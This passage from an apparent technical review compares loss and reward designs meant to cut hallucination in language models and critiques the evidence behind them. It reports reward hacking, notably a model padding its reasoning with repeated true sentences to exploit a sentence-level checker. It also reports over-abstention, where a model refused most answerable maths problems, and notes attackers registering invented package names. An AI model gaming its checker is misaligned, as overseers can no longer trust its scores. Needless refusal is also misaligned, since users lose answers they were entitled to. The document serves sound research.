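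If right-or-wrong rewards are the main cause, wrong answers should become more common under that reward with or without SFT first, and the error penalty should prevent most of the increase. If the training pipeline matters more, copies that had SFT first should make fewer errors than copies trained with reinforcement learning alone, even under the same reward. Both could contribute, and the experiment would show which effect was larger.

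A university could run this experiment with small models. Song and colleagues needed about 150 GPU-hours to train a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters for 200 steps. The experiment would take twelve such runs (two pipelines with reinforcement learning, two rewards and three repeats), or about 1,800 GPU-hours, plus a smaller amount for SFT. Small models know fewer facts and may respond differently from the strongest ones, so the result would need checking at a larger scale. Frontier developers are best placed to do that because they can save and test a copy of a model after every training stage.

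## The case for mixing likelihood and preference terms in one loss

Some researchers add a likelihood loss and a preference loss together instead of applying them in separate stages. Each loss can fail on its own in a way that the other might prevent.

### How each loss can fail alone

Suppose the obscure botanist did die in 1874, but a model assigns that year a probability of 10% and 1912 a probability of 30%. Training on texts that state the right year makes 1874 more probable. Probabilities add up to 1, so the other answers become less probable overall, but the likelihood loss has no term that specifically lowers the probability of 1912. If 1874 rises to 20% and the other answers shrink in proportion, 1912 falls only to about 27% and remains more probable than the right year.

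A preference loss makes the rejected answer, 1912, less probable, but the DPO loss can fall even when the preferred answer, 1874, also becomes less probable. This table uses $\beta=1$ and computes the likelihood loss for 1874 only.

| | 1874 | 1912 | Other answers | Preference loss | Likelihood loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 10% | 70% | 0.69 | 1.61 | 2.30 |
| Both years fall | 10% | 1% | 89% | 0.18 | 2.30 | 2.48 |
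| The right year rises | 25% | 2.5% | 72.5% | 0.18 | 1.39 | 1.57 |

The last two rows have the same preference loss. In the second row, the right year's probability has halved and the rejected year's has fallen to a tenth of its starting value. In the third, the right year's has grown by a quarter and the rejected year's has fallen to a quarter of its starting value. In both rows, the ratio of final to starting probability is five times as large for the right year as for the rejected year, and the DPO loss depends only on how these two ratios compare. Researchers call the fall in the preferred answer's probability likelihood displacement. If the other answers are all wrong years, the model in the second row is wrong 90% of the time, up from 80%, even though its preference loss has improved a great deal.

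Adding the likelihood loss with a weight of 1 makes the second row worse than the starting point and the third row better. Any positive weight would favour the third row over the second. But the second row becomes worse than the starting point only when the weight exceeds about 0.74, so a very small likelihood term may not prevent displacement.

The added term also helps only if the preferred answer is true. If careless raters had preferred a false year, that year would have a probability of 25% in the third row but only 10% in the second.

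Afanasyev and Iov (2026) tested a loss of this kind in *SLIME*. It has a likelihood term for the preferred response and a penalty that keeps the words of the rejected response from becoming extremely improbable. The penalty is there because rejected responses often contain good grammar and partly correct reasoning. A third term widens the gap between the two responses but drops to zero once the gap is wide enough, a stopping point that DPO lacks.

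On Gemma3-4B, the full loss scored 6.15 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality. Without the likelihood term, the score fell to 5.21, close to DPO's 5.15, while removing any other part left it at 5.74 or higher. This fits a conclusion from an earlier survey, *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (2024), that adding a supervised loss makes preference training more stable on reasoning and specialised tasks. But MT-Bench doesn't measure hallucination, and the scores don't show whether the preferred responses had become less probable.

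### Invented package names

The clearest test on hallucination itself concerns software packages. Models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register an invented name and publish malicious code under it. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) trained two DeepSeek-Coder models to stop inventing packages.

They began with 20 programming requests. The model wrote code for each one and listed the packages it needed, and a program looked up every name in a saved copy of PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. The researchers then trained the model on its own labelled lists, using a different loss for each group of tokens:

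$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{likelihood}}^{\text{valid names}}+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppression}}^{\text{invented names}}+\lambda_3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{likelihood}}^{\text{other tokens}}.$$

The weights were 1, 1.25 and 1. The suppression term for an invented name $y^-$ is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

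which is the DPO loss without the preferred response. The last term holds the remaining text near what the model already writes.

Separating the tokens matters because one list can contain both real package names, such as matplotlib, and invented ones, such as quickplot. A likelihood loss on the whole list would make quickplot more probable, and suppressing the whole list would make matplotlib less probable. A mask keeps the two losses from acting on the same token.

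The table gives invented names as a share of all the names a model listed, and its average score on four coding tests.

| | 7B: invented | 7B: coding | 16B: invented | 16B: coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.2% | 67.0 | 27.8% | 77.4 |
| Without suppression | 12.1% | 68.1 | 24.1% | 64.0 |
| Without likelihood on valid names | 12.4% | 68.7 | 7.1% | 62.0 |
| All three terms | 2.6% | 68.6 | 6.1% | 73.2 |

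The full loss cut the rate by 88% in the smaller model and by 78% in the larger one. In the smaller model, each partial version achieved about half of the full reduction. In the larger model, suppression without any likelihood term for valid names cut the rate by 20.6 points, compared with 21.6 for the full loss. The likelihood term seems to have helped protect the larger model's coding ability, although it still fell by about 4 points with the full loss.

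Spracklen and colleagues report that an early version without the third term badly damaged the models' coding and sometimes made them write without stopping, but they don't give figures for the effect of removing it.

The comparison is weaker than the table suggests, because the versions had different training settings. For the 7B model, the full loss used five times the learning rate of the partial versions, and its results come from checkpoint 60 instead of checkpoint 15. For the 16B model, the version without suppression had the lowest learning rate and the earliest checkpoint of the three. In both models, the versions that invented few names also had higher learning rates and later checkpoints. The experiment shows that the full recipe works, but it can't show how much each term contributes.

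Gradient ascent, which uses only one term, also did fairly well. It trains the model to make invented names less probable, and it reduced the rate to 7.2% in the smaller model and 13.8% in the larger one, with almost no change in coding scores. For the larger model, a developer would have to choose between fewer invented names and better code.

The test requests were rewordings of the 20 training requests, so the results don't show how the models would handle new programming tasks. The registry check confirms only that a package exists, so a model could score well by recommending real packages that are useless for the task.

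### Raising the weight of a factual term

Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, added a factual term to ordinary SFT and varied its weight. They labelled the factual claims in the training responses with a risk score, which is higher for claims with weak support. For a risky token to which the model gives probability $p$, the added penalty is proportional to

$$-\log(1-p).$$

This is about 0.1 when $p$ is 10% and 4.6 when $p$ is 99%, so it mainly affects confident predictions. Like a preference loss, it can push a token's probability down, but it isn't one because it doesn't compare answers.

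The likelihood loss pulls the same token the other way. If the penalty has an effective weight of $k$ on that token, the two balance at

$$p=\frac{1}{1+k},$$

which is 91% for $k=0.1$ and 50% for $k=1$. The weight therefore works as a limit on how sure the model can become of a doubtful claim.

Xu and colleagues apply the penalty to a token only if it is the model's first choice and would remain so after its probability was reduced in proportion to its risk. Oddly, this means the penalty never applies to the least supported claims, because the maximum risk score would reduce the probability to zero.

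These are the results for Qwen3-4B. The factual average covers three tests and the general average covers four, including IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about things like format and length. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Weight | Factual average | General average | IFEval | General average without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT only) | 74.0 | 75.4 | 60.8 | 80.2 |
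| 0.01 | 73.7 | 74.2 | 53.4 | 81.2 |
| 0.1 | 74.5 | 77.1 | 63.4 | 81.6 |
| 0.5 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 51.8 | 80.5 |
| 1.0 | 74.1 | 73.9 | 54.5 | 80.3 |

Xu and colleagues say that a higher weight improves factual performance at the expense of general ability. The results give little support for the factual improvement, since the factual average stays within a point and a weight of 1 is barely better than no penalty. The general average does fall at high weights, but almost entirely because of IFEval. The IFEval score also drops by 7 points at a weight of 0.01 and then rises by 10 at 0.1, which looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of the weight.

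The gains were larger in two other models, with the factual average rising from 73.0 to 75.7 in Qwen3-8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 in Llama 3.1 8B. However, the factual questions came with retrieved passages, and the third test checks whether a text agrees with its source. The tests therefore measure how well a model uses supplied evidence, and the results are only weak evidence of how well it recalls facts unaided.

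### Six objectives on the same data

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six fine-tuning objectives in *Objective Matters*, holding the data, models and optimisation settings fixed. One of them, ORPO, adds a preference term to the likelihood loss. The others included plain SFT, DPO, and training with a penalty for drift from the original model.

The study measured behaviour related to hallucination more than hallucination itself. Its main outcomes were performance on the trained task, how often "jailbreak" prompts got the model to give harmful answers, and whether the model came to agree with narcissistic, psychopathic or manipulative statements. TruthfulQA was a secondary measure, and its scores stayed largely stable under most objectives. The study therefore gives little evidence on whether mixing the losses makes a model more truthful.

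DPO and ORPO offer the most useful comparison for the related behaviours, because both trained on the same pairs of safe and unsafe responses and ORPO added the likelihood term. In Llama 3.1 8B trained on grade-school mathematics, jailbreaks succeeded 9.1% of the time after DPO and 6.8% after ORPO, averaged over different lengths of training. On the other three datasets, the two success rates were within a percentage point of each other, well inside the margin of error. Agreement with the antisocial statements grew in long DPO runs but not in ORPO runs.

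The model trained with ORPO also learned the task less well. After the longest training, it solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 73.5% for a variant of SFT in which some prompts explicitly ask for bad behaviour. The two methods had similar jailbreak rates.

Vennemeyer and colleagues hypothesize that the likelihood term anchors the model, which would fit the arithmetic of displacement. The plain drift penalty prevented the personality change equally well, so a developer may not need a likelihood term for that purpose.

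### A preference for sound reasoning

A model that reasons before answering can make mistakes in the reasoning or the answer. DPO normally treats both as one response, and Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Matters* that the training then mostly affects the answer. Hallucination fell about as much when the two responses in each preference pair had identical reasoning and differed only in the answer.

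Their evidence comes from vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. They kept DPO on whole responses and added a second preference term with a weight of $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RC}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x,c^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x,c^+)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x,c^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x,c^-)}\right]\right).$$

Here $x$ is the picture and question, $a$ is the preferred answer, $c^+$ is sound reasoning, and $c^-$ is reasoning from which the researchers deleted the words most closely tied to the picture. The loss falls as the probability of the same answer $a$ after $c^+$ rises relative to its probability after $c^-$.

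The table shows the percentage of picture descriptions that mention an object that isn't in the picture, for four models with about 7 billion parameters each. OPA-DPO is an existing method that trains on whole responses.

| Model | Original | OPA-DPO | With the reasoning term |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7 | 40.0 | 21.7 |
| MM-Eureka | 34.0 | 29.0 | 21.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL | 30.7 | 30.3 | 18.7 |
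| OpenVLThinker | 31.7 | 27.0 | 24.3 |

The test used 300 pictures, so the two methods differ by only eight descriptions for OpenVLThinker, but the other differences are large. Some of the improvement comes from how Kong and colleagues chose their training examples. But when they removed one component at a time, hallucination rose most without the reasoning term. The best weight was 0.1, and larger weights made the results worse.

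A possible drawback of the formula is that, like any preference loss, it can fall because the second probability drops. The model then becomes less likely to give the right answer after faulty reasoning. A model trained this way relies more on its reasoning, which helps if the reasoning is usually sound but makes it harder to recover from errors if it isn't.

In *Seeing Through the Chain*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) combine even more terms. They sum a preference term over the reasoning alone, a preference term over the whole response, and an anchor that penalises the model when the preferred response's probability, relative to the reference model, falls below a set level. They added the anchor to counter displacement. Before this stage, they fine-tune the model on shortened reasoning with the likelihood loss.

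In both studies, answers after accurate reasoning almost never contained hallucinations, while answers after hallucinated reasoning often did. Fang and colleagues treat this as evidence that errors spread from the reasoning to the answer. That is plausible, but a confusing picture could also cause errors in both.

It is unclear how much of this applies to recalling facts from memory. A vision-language model can check its reasoning against the image it was given, but a text model that misremembers where a botanist worked may reason validly from that mistake to a wrong date. A preference for well-supported reasoning would help only if someone had checked the remembered facts.

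### Leaving false text out of the loss

Masking can also work without a preference term. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, used SFT to teach models to check their own answers. In each training example, the model answers a question, answers a related question that tests its first answer, and then answers the original question again. If the first and last answers disagree, the example ends with an abstention.

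For the botanist, a model might first answer 1912, then say in reply to the test question that he died in the 1870s, and finally change its answer to 1874. The example should teach the model to notice the conflict and abstain. But the likelihood loss covers every token, so it also trains the model to answer 1912. The researchers therefore left false stages out of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{j:\,H_j=0}\;\sum_{t\in s_j}\log p_\theta(t\mid\text{preceding text}),$$

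where $H_j$ is 1 if stage $s_j$ contains a false answer and 0 otherwise. The model still reads the false stages as context, so it can learn how to respond to them. The survey of fine-tuning with limited data recommends a similar step for preference losses: leaving out formatting tokens, which would otherwise receive conflicting signals because they appear in both responses.

Altinisik and colleagues trained eight models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on TriviaQA questions. For three of these models, the table gives the shares of test questions each one answered correctly and incorrectly; they abstained on the rest.

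| Model | Original: right, wrong | No masking: right, wrong | False stages masked: right, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77%, 22% | 71%, 7% | 74%, 10% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57%, 43% | 44%, 7% | 53%, 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64%, 21% | 61%, 15% | 62%, 12% |

Learning to self-check greatly reduced wrong answers, with or without masking. Masking preserved more right answers in all eight models, but five of them also gave more wrong answers with it. This fits poorly with the idea that unmasked training mainly teaches false facts, because masking should then have reduced errors. In most of the models, masking seems mainly to have reduced abstention.

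Averaged over the eight models, masking added 3.3 right answers and 1.8 wrong answers per 100 questions. Masking is therefore the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 1.9 times the credit for a right one.

The self-checking carried over only partly to other questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the share of Gemma-2-9B's attempted answers that were correct rose from 44% to 56% with masking.

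### Whether the mixture deserves the credit

The largest reductions in these studies come from tasks where someone could label the errors reliably, because a registry lists the packages, annotations list the objects in a picture, and TriviaQA has reference answers. Those labels may matter more than the combined loss. F-DPO, which uses factual labels to correct preference pairs, achieved large reductions without a likelihood term on prompts like those in its training data. If the labels were unreliable, a likelihood term would reinforce false preferred answers along with true ones.

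The weights are also specific to each study. Afanasyev and Iov gave their likelihood term a weight of 0.1, Spracklen and colleagues gave suppression 1.25, and Vennemeyer and colleagues gave ORPO's preference term 0.05. These numbers can't be compared, because the size of a term also depends on $\beta$ and on whether the loss sums over a response or averages over its tokens. A developer with a new model or task would have to search for new weights. Searching can also make a method look better than it is. The main PRISM result for Qwen3-4B is the best of the settings in the table above, which were measured on the same tests.

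Few researchers have varied likelihood, preference and reasoning-oriented terms together. Nikazad and Ramanujan trained on solutions and on verdicts only separately. Fang and colleagues come closest, but their anchor is not a full likelihood loss and their models work with images. Testing three values for each of three weights takes 27 training runs, or 81 with three runs per combination. This is affordable for a model with a few billion parameters but very expensive for a large one.

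All the models in these experiments have 16 billion parameters or fewer, and the summed losses apply to collected text, much of it written by the models themselves. The strongest current models also go through extensive reinforcement learning, often after any preference training. If the reward at that stage favours guessing, it could undo the caution learned from an earlier loss, and these studies didn't test whether their gains would last through reinforcement learning.

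## The case for adding factuality and uncertainty to the reasoning reward

The right-or-wrong reward in reasoning RL gives a correct answer full credit even if the model guessed it or reached it through false statements. Researchers still disagree about whether this makes reasoning models hallucinate more, but several groups have changed the reward. Some check each step of the reasoning against evidence. Others give abstaining a higher reward than a wrong answer, or have the model output a confidence estimate and score that too.

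### Checking the reasoning sentence by sentence

Atmakuru and Goyal found that models memorise false statements from responses with a correct final answer, such as a false claim that a botanist studied in Leipzig.

To prevent this, Li and Ng combined their answer and factuality rewards with a correction for each sentence, in a method called FSPO (factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization). If output $i$ has the advantage $A_i$, every token in its sentence $z_j$ gets

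$$\hat A_{i,t}=\begin{cases}R_{\mathrm{factuality}}(z_j)\,\lvert A_i\rvert & \text{if the evidence supports }(+1)\text{ or contradicts }(-1)\text{ the sentence,}\\ A_i & \text{if the evidence is neutral.}\end{cases}$$

If the output with the Leipzig sentence has an advantage of +2, the tokens in that sentence get −2 and the other tokens keep +2.

Li and Ng argue that this also helps a model move away from a wrong answer it is certain of, because a true or false sentence always produces a training signal. The argument holds only if the outputs in a group earn different rewards. If the model gives the same reasoning and the same wrong year every time, all the advantages are zero, so flipping their signs has no effect.

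They trained three models on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 multi-step factual questions that came with Wikipedia passages. A small checking model, HHEM-2.1, compared each sentence with the passages. The table gives the share of truthful or correct answers before and after training.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (pretrained) | 38.2% → 58.4% | 48.0% → 83.0% | 65.2% → 89.5% | 35.7% → 75.5% |
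| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% → 54.0% | 38.4% → 64.7% | 73.2% → 89.4% | 51.6% → 74.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 26.4% → 41.1% | 36.7% → 67.1% | 77.5% → 86.2% | 33.1% → 68.3% |

All three models started below chance on HaluEval, so part of that gain probably comes from learning the answer format. Ordinary GRPO on the same data is a fairer baseline. With the pretrained Qwen model, FSPO scored higher than GRPO on both HaluEval and MATH-500 throughout training. FSPO also beat a version that added the factuality scores to the reward but did not flip the signs, so the flip itself seems to help.

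### How much the factuality score contributes

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, combined three terms:

$$R=r_{\mathrm{format}}+r_{\mathrm{correct}}+r_{\mathrm{fact}}.$$

The first reward component is 1 for a correctly formatted response and −1 otherwise. The second is 2 for a right answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. The third is the share of factual claims in the reasoning that an external knowledge source supports, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

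They trained two reasoning models with 7 billion parameters and tested them on 300 questions from SimpleQA. The distilled Qwen 7B model's wrong answers fell from 78% to 58%, but it got five of the 300 questions right both before and after training. The whole improvement came from refusals. Ren and colleagues also trained this model with parts of the reward removed or changed, which shows where the refusals came from:

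| Reward | SimpleQA, wrong | Chinese SimpleQA, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Format and facts | 80.7% | 75.3% |
| Format and answer | 60.7% | 41.0% |
| All three terms | 57.7% | 58.3% |
| All three, but a refusal earns −1 | 78.7% | 84.3% |

Ren and colleagues' results suggest that rewarding refusals caused most of the reduction in errors, although they credit the supervision of the reasoning. Without the reward for refusals, the full reward did no better than the format term alone. Adding the factuality score to the format term slightly increased errors. Adding it to the format and answer terms removed nine errors on SimpleQA but raised the error rate on the Chinese test by 17 points. The factuality score may have helped reasoning, since the model trained on format and facts scored 47% on GPQA, compared with 39% for format alone.

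### A stricter version for small models

Factuality scores might work better when the model has the evidence in front of it. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, trained models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters to answer questions from a supplied passage. In their method, FaithRL, a wrong final answer gives every token in the reasoning a reward of −1. If the answer is right, the tokens in each sentence get

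$$R_{\mathrm{cot}}=\begin{cases}1-R_{\mathrm{inf}}-R_{\mathrm{rep}} & \text{if the passage supports the sentence,}\\ -1 & \text{if it does not,}\end{cases}$$

where $R_{\mathrm{inf}}$ and $R_{\mathrm{rep}}$ are penalties for repetition and the reward can't fall below −1.

When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, FaithRL also cuts the reasoning off just before that sentence and resamples the rest. The original and resampled versions share the same opening, so any difference in their rewards comes from what follows it.

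The table gives averages over five question-answering tests. The first figure in each cell is the share of answers that a judge model found faithful to the passage, and the second is accuracy, measured by word overlap with the reference answer.

| Model | Original | GRPO | FSPO | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 66.2, 44.9 | 77.3, 38.7 | 69.5, 54.2 | 79.8, 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3, 60.2 | 80.0, 63.7 | 81.7, 61.5 | 83.5, 65.1 |
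| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1, 69.3 | 81.8, 69.9 | 90.2, 69.5 | 91.5, 73.7 |

FaithRL did best on both measures in all three models. The FSPO column is also an independent test of Li and Ng's method, with the prompt changed to include the passage. FSPO clearly improved the distilled model but barely changed the other two. Ordinary GRPO made Qwen3-1.7B's answers 8 points less faithful, which supports the worry about rewarding only final answers, but it made the distilled model's answers more faithful.

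FaithRL improved the reasoning as well as the answers. When the distilled model answered correctly on the NewsQA test, the share of its reasoning sentences that were unsupported by the passage fell from 21.0% before training to 7.5% afterwards. Resampling seems to matter more than the sentence rewards. Without resampling, the distilled model's faithfulness was 67.2%, almost the same as before training.

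### Reasoning that exploits the checker

A checker that scores sentences separately can't measure whether a true sentence is useful, and averaging the scores doesn't solve this. If three of its four claims are true, a response scores 75%, and adding six true but irrelevant claims raises the score to 90%.

Nie and colleagues saw a model exploit this during training. The question was whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier. The model restated many times who had directed each film and copied both birth dates from the passage, but it never compared the dates. The checker did not flag the repeated sentences because they were true.

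This is why FaithRL penalises repetition. One penalty applies to a supported sentence that closely resembles an earlier one, and grows with each repetition, while the other applies to repeated phrases. Removing the phrase penalty lowered the distilled model's faithfulness by about 6 points and its accuracy by about 8, while removing the sentence penalty lowered them by about 2 and 1. Neither penalty would stop a model from padding its reasoning with new facts that are true but irrelevant.

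The checker, HHEM-2.1, also makes mistakes. Measured against annotators' labels for 200 responses, it had a precision of 86% and a recall of 83%. That is good enough to train on, but a model may learn to write the kinds of false sentences that the checker misses.

### Paying for "I don't know"

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, left the reasoning alone and changed only the reward for the final response:

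$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if the answer is correct,}\\ 0 & \text{if the model abstains,}\\ -1 & \text{if the answer is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

They compared it with a two-level reward that gives −1 for both abstentions and wrong answers. Take the earlier group of ten answers about the botanist, with two right years, six wrong ones and two abstentions. The two-level reward gives the same advantages as a reward of 1 or 0. With three levels, the mean reward is −0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.8, and abstentions no longer count as errors:

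| Response | Two-level reward | Advantage | Three-level reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right year (2 outputs) | +1 | +2.00 | +1 | +1.75 |
| Abstains (2 outputs) | −1 | −0.50 | 0 | +0.50 |
| Wrong year (6 outputs) | −1 | −0.50 | −1 | −0.75 |

With three reward levels, an abstention gets a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group. If the model had been right six times and wrong twice, abstaining would have had an advantage of −0.5. The reward favours answering when the model is right more than half the time it tries, which is the threshold for an error penalty of 1. The table shows that a few correct answers aren't enough to discourage abstention, although Wei and colleagues say that any group with a correct answer does so.

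The difference is greatest when none of the model's answers gives the right year. With eight wrong answers and two abstentions, the two-level reward provides no training signal, while the three-level reward gives each abstention an advantage of +2.

Wei and colleagues trained their models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives averages for answers from memory. R-Tuning is SFT in which "I don't know" replaces the reference answer to any question the model failed to answer correctly in 256 attempts. The last column is calculated from the other two.

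| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none added | 32.1% | 53.1% | 38% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 37% |
| Two-level reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 37% |
| Three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none added | 22.7% | 61.4% | 27% |
| R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 46% |
| Two-level reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 29% |
| Three-level reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 59% |

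The two-level reward produced the most right answers and the most wrong ones. With the three-level reward, Llama gave about 6 fewer right answers and about 43 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Accuracy on attempted questions rose to about 60% in both models, so they abstained mainly where they would have been wrong. When the prompt included search results, Llama's wrong answers fell from 54% to 19% and its right answers rose from 38% to 44%.

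Wei and colleagues also tried three ways of adding a score for reasoning quality. On CRAG, the share of wrong answers stayed between 19.1% and 19.4% in every version. Together with the KnowRL results, this suggests that rewarding abstention reduces wrong answers more than checking the reasoning does, at least on short factual questions.

### Abstaining too much

A model can also learn to withhold answers that it would have got right. In an extreme case, Llama 3.1 8B solved 83% of GSM8K problems before training, but after R-Tuning on factual questions it solved 2% and abstained on 91%. The model trained with the three-level reward solved 85% and abstained on fewer than 3%.

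The three-level reward can fail in the same way if the checker is too strict. When Wei and colleagues replaced their model-based checker with a simple rule-based one, the trained model answered only 3.6% of the CRAG questions and got all of them wrong. If a checker rejects correct answers because of their wording, the model learns to abstain even on questions it could answer.

The size of the reward for abstaining also matters. The results below are for CRAG with search results supplied. The second column gives the equivalent error penalty if an abstention scored zero.

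| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent error penalty | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/3 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 is best and that 0.5 leads to excessive abstention. But they scored the models by right answers minus wrong ones, so each wrong answer loses one point. If each wrong answer loses three points instead, the model trained with 0.5 scores about 3 and the one trained with 0 scores about −2. A developer should therefore decide how harmful an error is before calling a model too cautious.

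Even a suitable reward doesn't guarantee that a model abstains on the right questions. Ren and colleagues ran both KnowRL and TruthRL on Skywork-OR1-7B, a reasoning model, and sampled five responses to each question. The shares of right answers are calculated from their figures for wrong answers and refusals.

| Training | SimpleQA: right, wrong | Chinese SimpleQA: right, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 4.8%, 59.5% | 7.1%, 57.9% |
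| KnowRL | 3.2%, 40.2% | 3.3%, 28.4% |
| TruthRL | 4.3%, 49.1% | 4.6%, 32.6% |

On SimpleQA, KnowRL removed about a third of the wrong answers and a third of the right ones. On the Chinese test, it removed about half of each. Refusing at random would have had the same effect. Ren and colleagues say the model learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge, but these figures suggest it only learned to refuse more often. TruthRL was slightly more selective. This model knows so few of the answers that refusing is nearly always the right decision, so a test with more questions it can answer would better measure its judgement.

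### Paying for honest confidence

Instead of abstaining, a model can give its best guess and state how likely the guess is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence $p$. Its reward is

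$$R=z-(p-z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule.

If the answer has a chance $q$ of being right, the expected Brier score is $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$, so the expected reward is

$$q-(p-q)^2-q(1-q)=q^2-(p-q)^2.$$

The last term is zero only when $p=q$, so the expected reward is highest when the model states the real chance that its answer is right. That expected reward is $q^2$, which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right, so the reward also favours the model's best guess. In the botanist example, answering 1874 with a stated confidence of 30% earns 0.09 on average, while stating 100% earns −0.40.

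Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, the honest guess would score −0.21, while a deliberately false answer with 0% confidence would score 0. Damani and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, can also favor deliberate errors, even when combined with the correctness term. The honest guess would then score 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, and a deliberate error would score higher whenever the best guess had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

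RLCR doesn't teach a model to abstain, because guessing never has a negative expected reward if the model states its confidence honestly. Users therefore see fewer false answers only if a person or program withholds low-confidence answers. How well this filtering works depends on how well the model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Damani and colleagues trained the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with supporting paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets. The classifier in the third row is a second language model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

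| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other tests: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

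RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from RLCR's reward, since asking the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty only reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. In a separate experiment on mathematics, RLCR reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10, again with similar accuracy. However, the classifier was better than RLCR at telling right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67).

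The HotpotQA result may make the task look easier than it is, because a missing paragraph gives the model a visible reason for doubt that it lacks when answering from memory.

### Attempts to repeat the calibration result

Later attempts with other models have been less successful. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics problems. The model's calibration error fell, but its AUROC didn't improve. It still stated a few high confidence values for right and wrong answers alike, and had only shifted them to match its average accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

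The cause they propose is that reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model actually states. If the model states the value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the update to that value's score is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i-J),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating $c_i$ and $J$ is the average over all values. If a model says "30%" once in a thousand answers, that value gets almost no reinforcement, however accurate it would be. Before training, Qwen3-8B and two other models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses.

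*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* describes a similar failure. Its 2026 experiment trained Qwen3-14B for 437 steps with a reward like RLCR's. Mean confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had done little tuning, so this is weak evidence by itself. However, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also reports that right and wrong answers receive the same few confidence values after RLCR. The starting model may explain why these results differ from those of Damani and colleagues, who began with a pretrained model. Both Qwen3 experiments used models that had already been through post-training, which tends to make stated confidence uniformly high.

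Wang and colleagues therefore add an SFT stage before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence. The target is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and 1 if the response is right, or 0 if it is wrong. With a 30% success rate, right responses get a target of 65% and wrong ones 15%, so the average target across all responses is still 30%. The model learns the confidence from every response but the reasoning only from correct ones. Across 16 tests and five reinforcement learning methods, this stage improved calibration and AUROC while accuracy stayed comparable.

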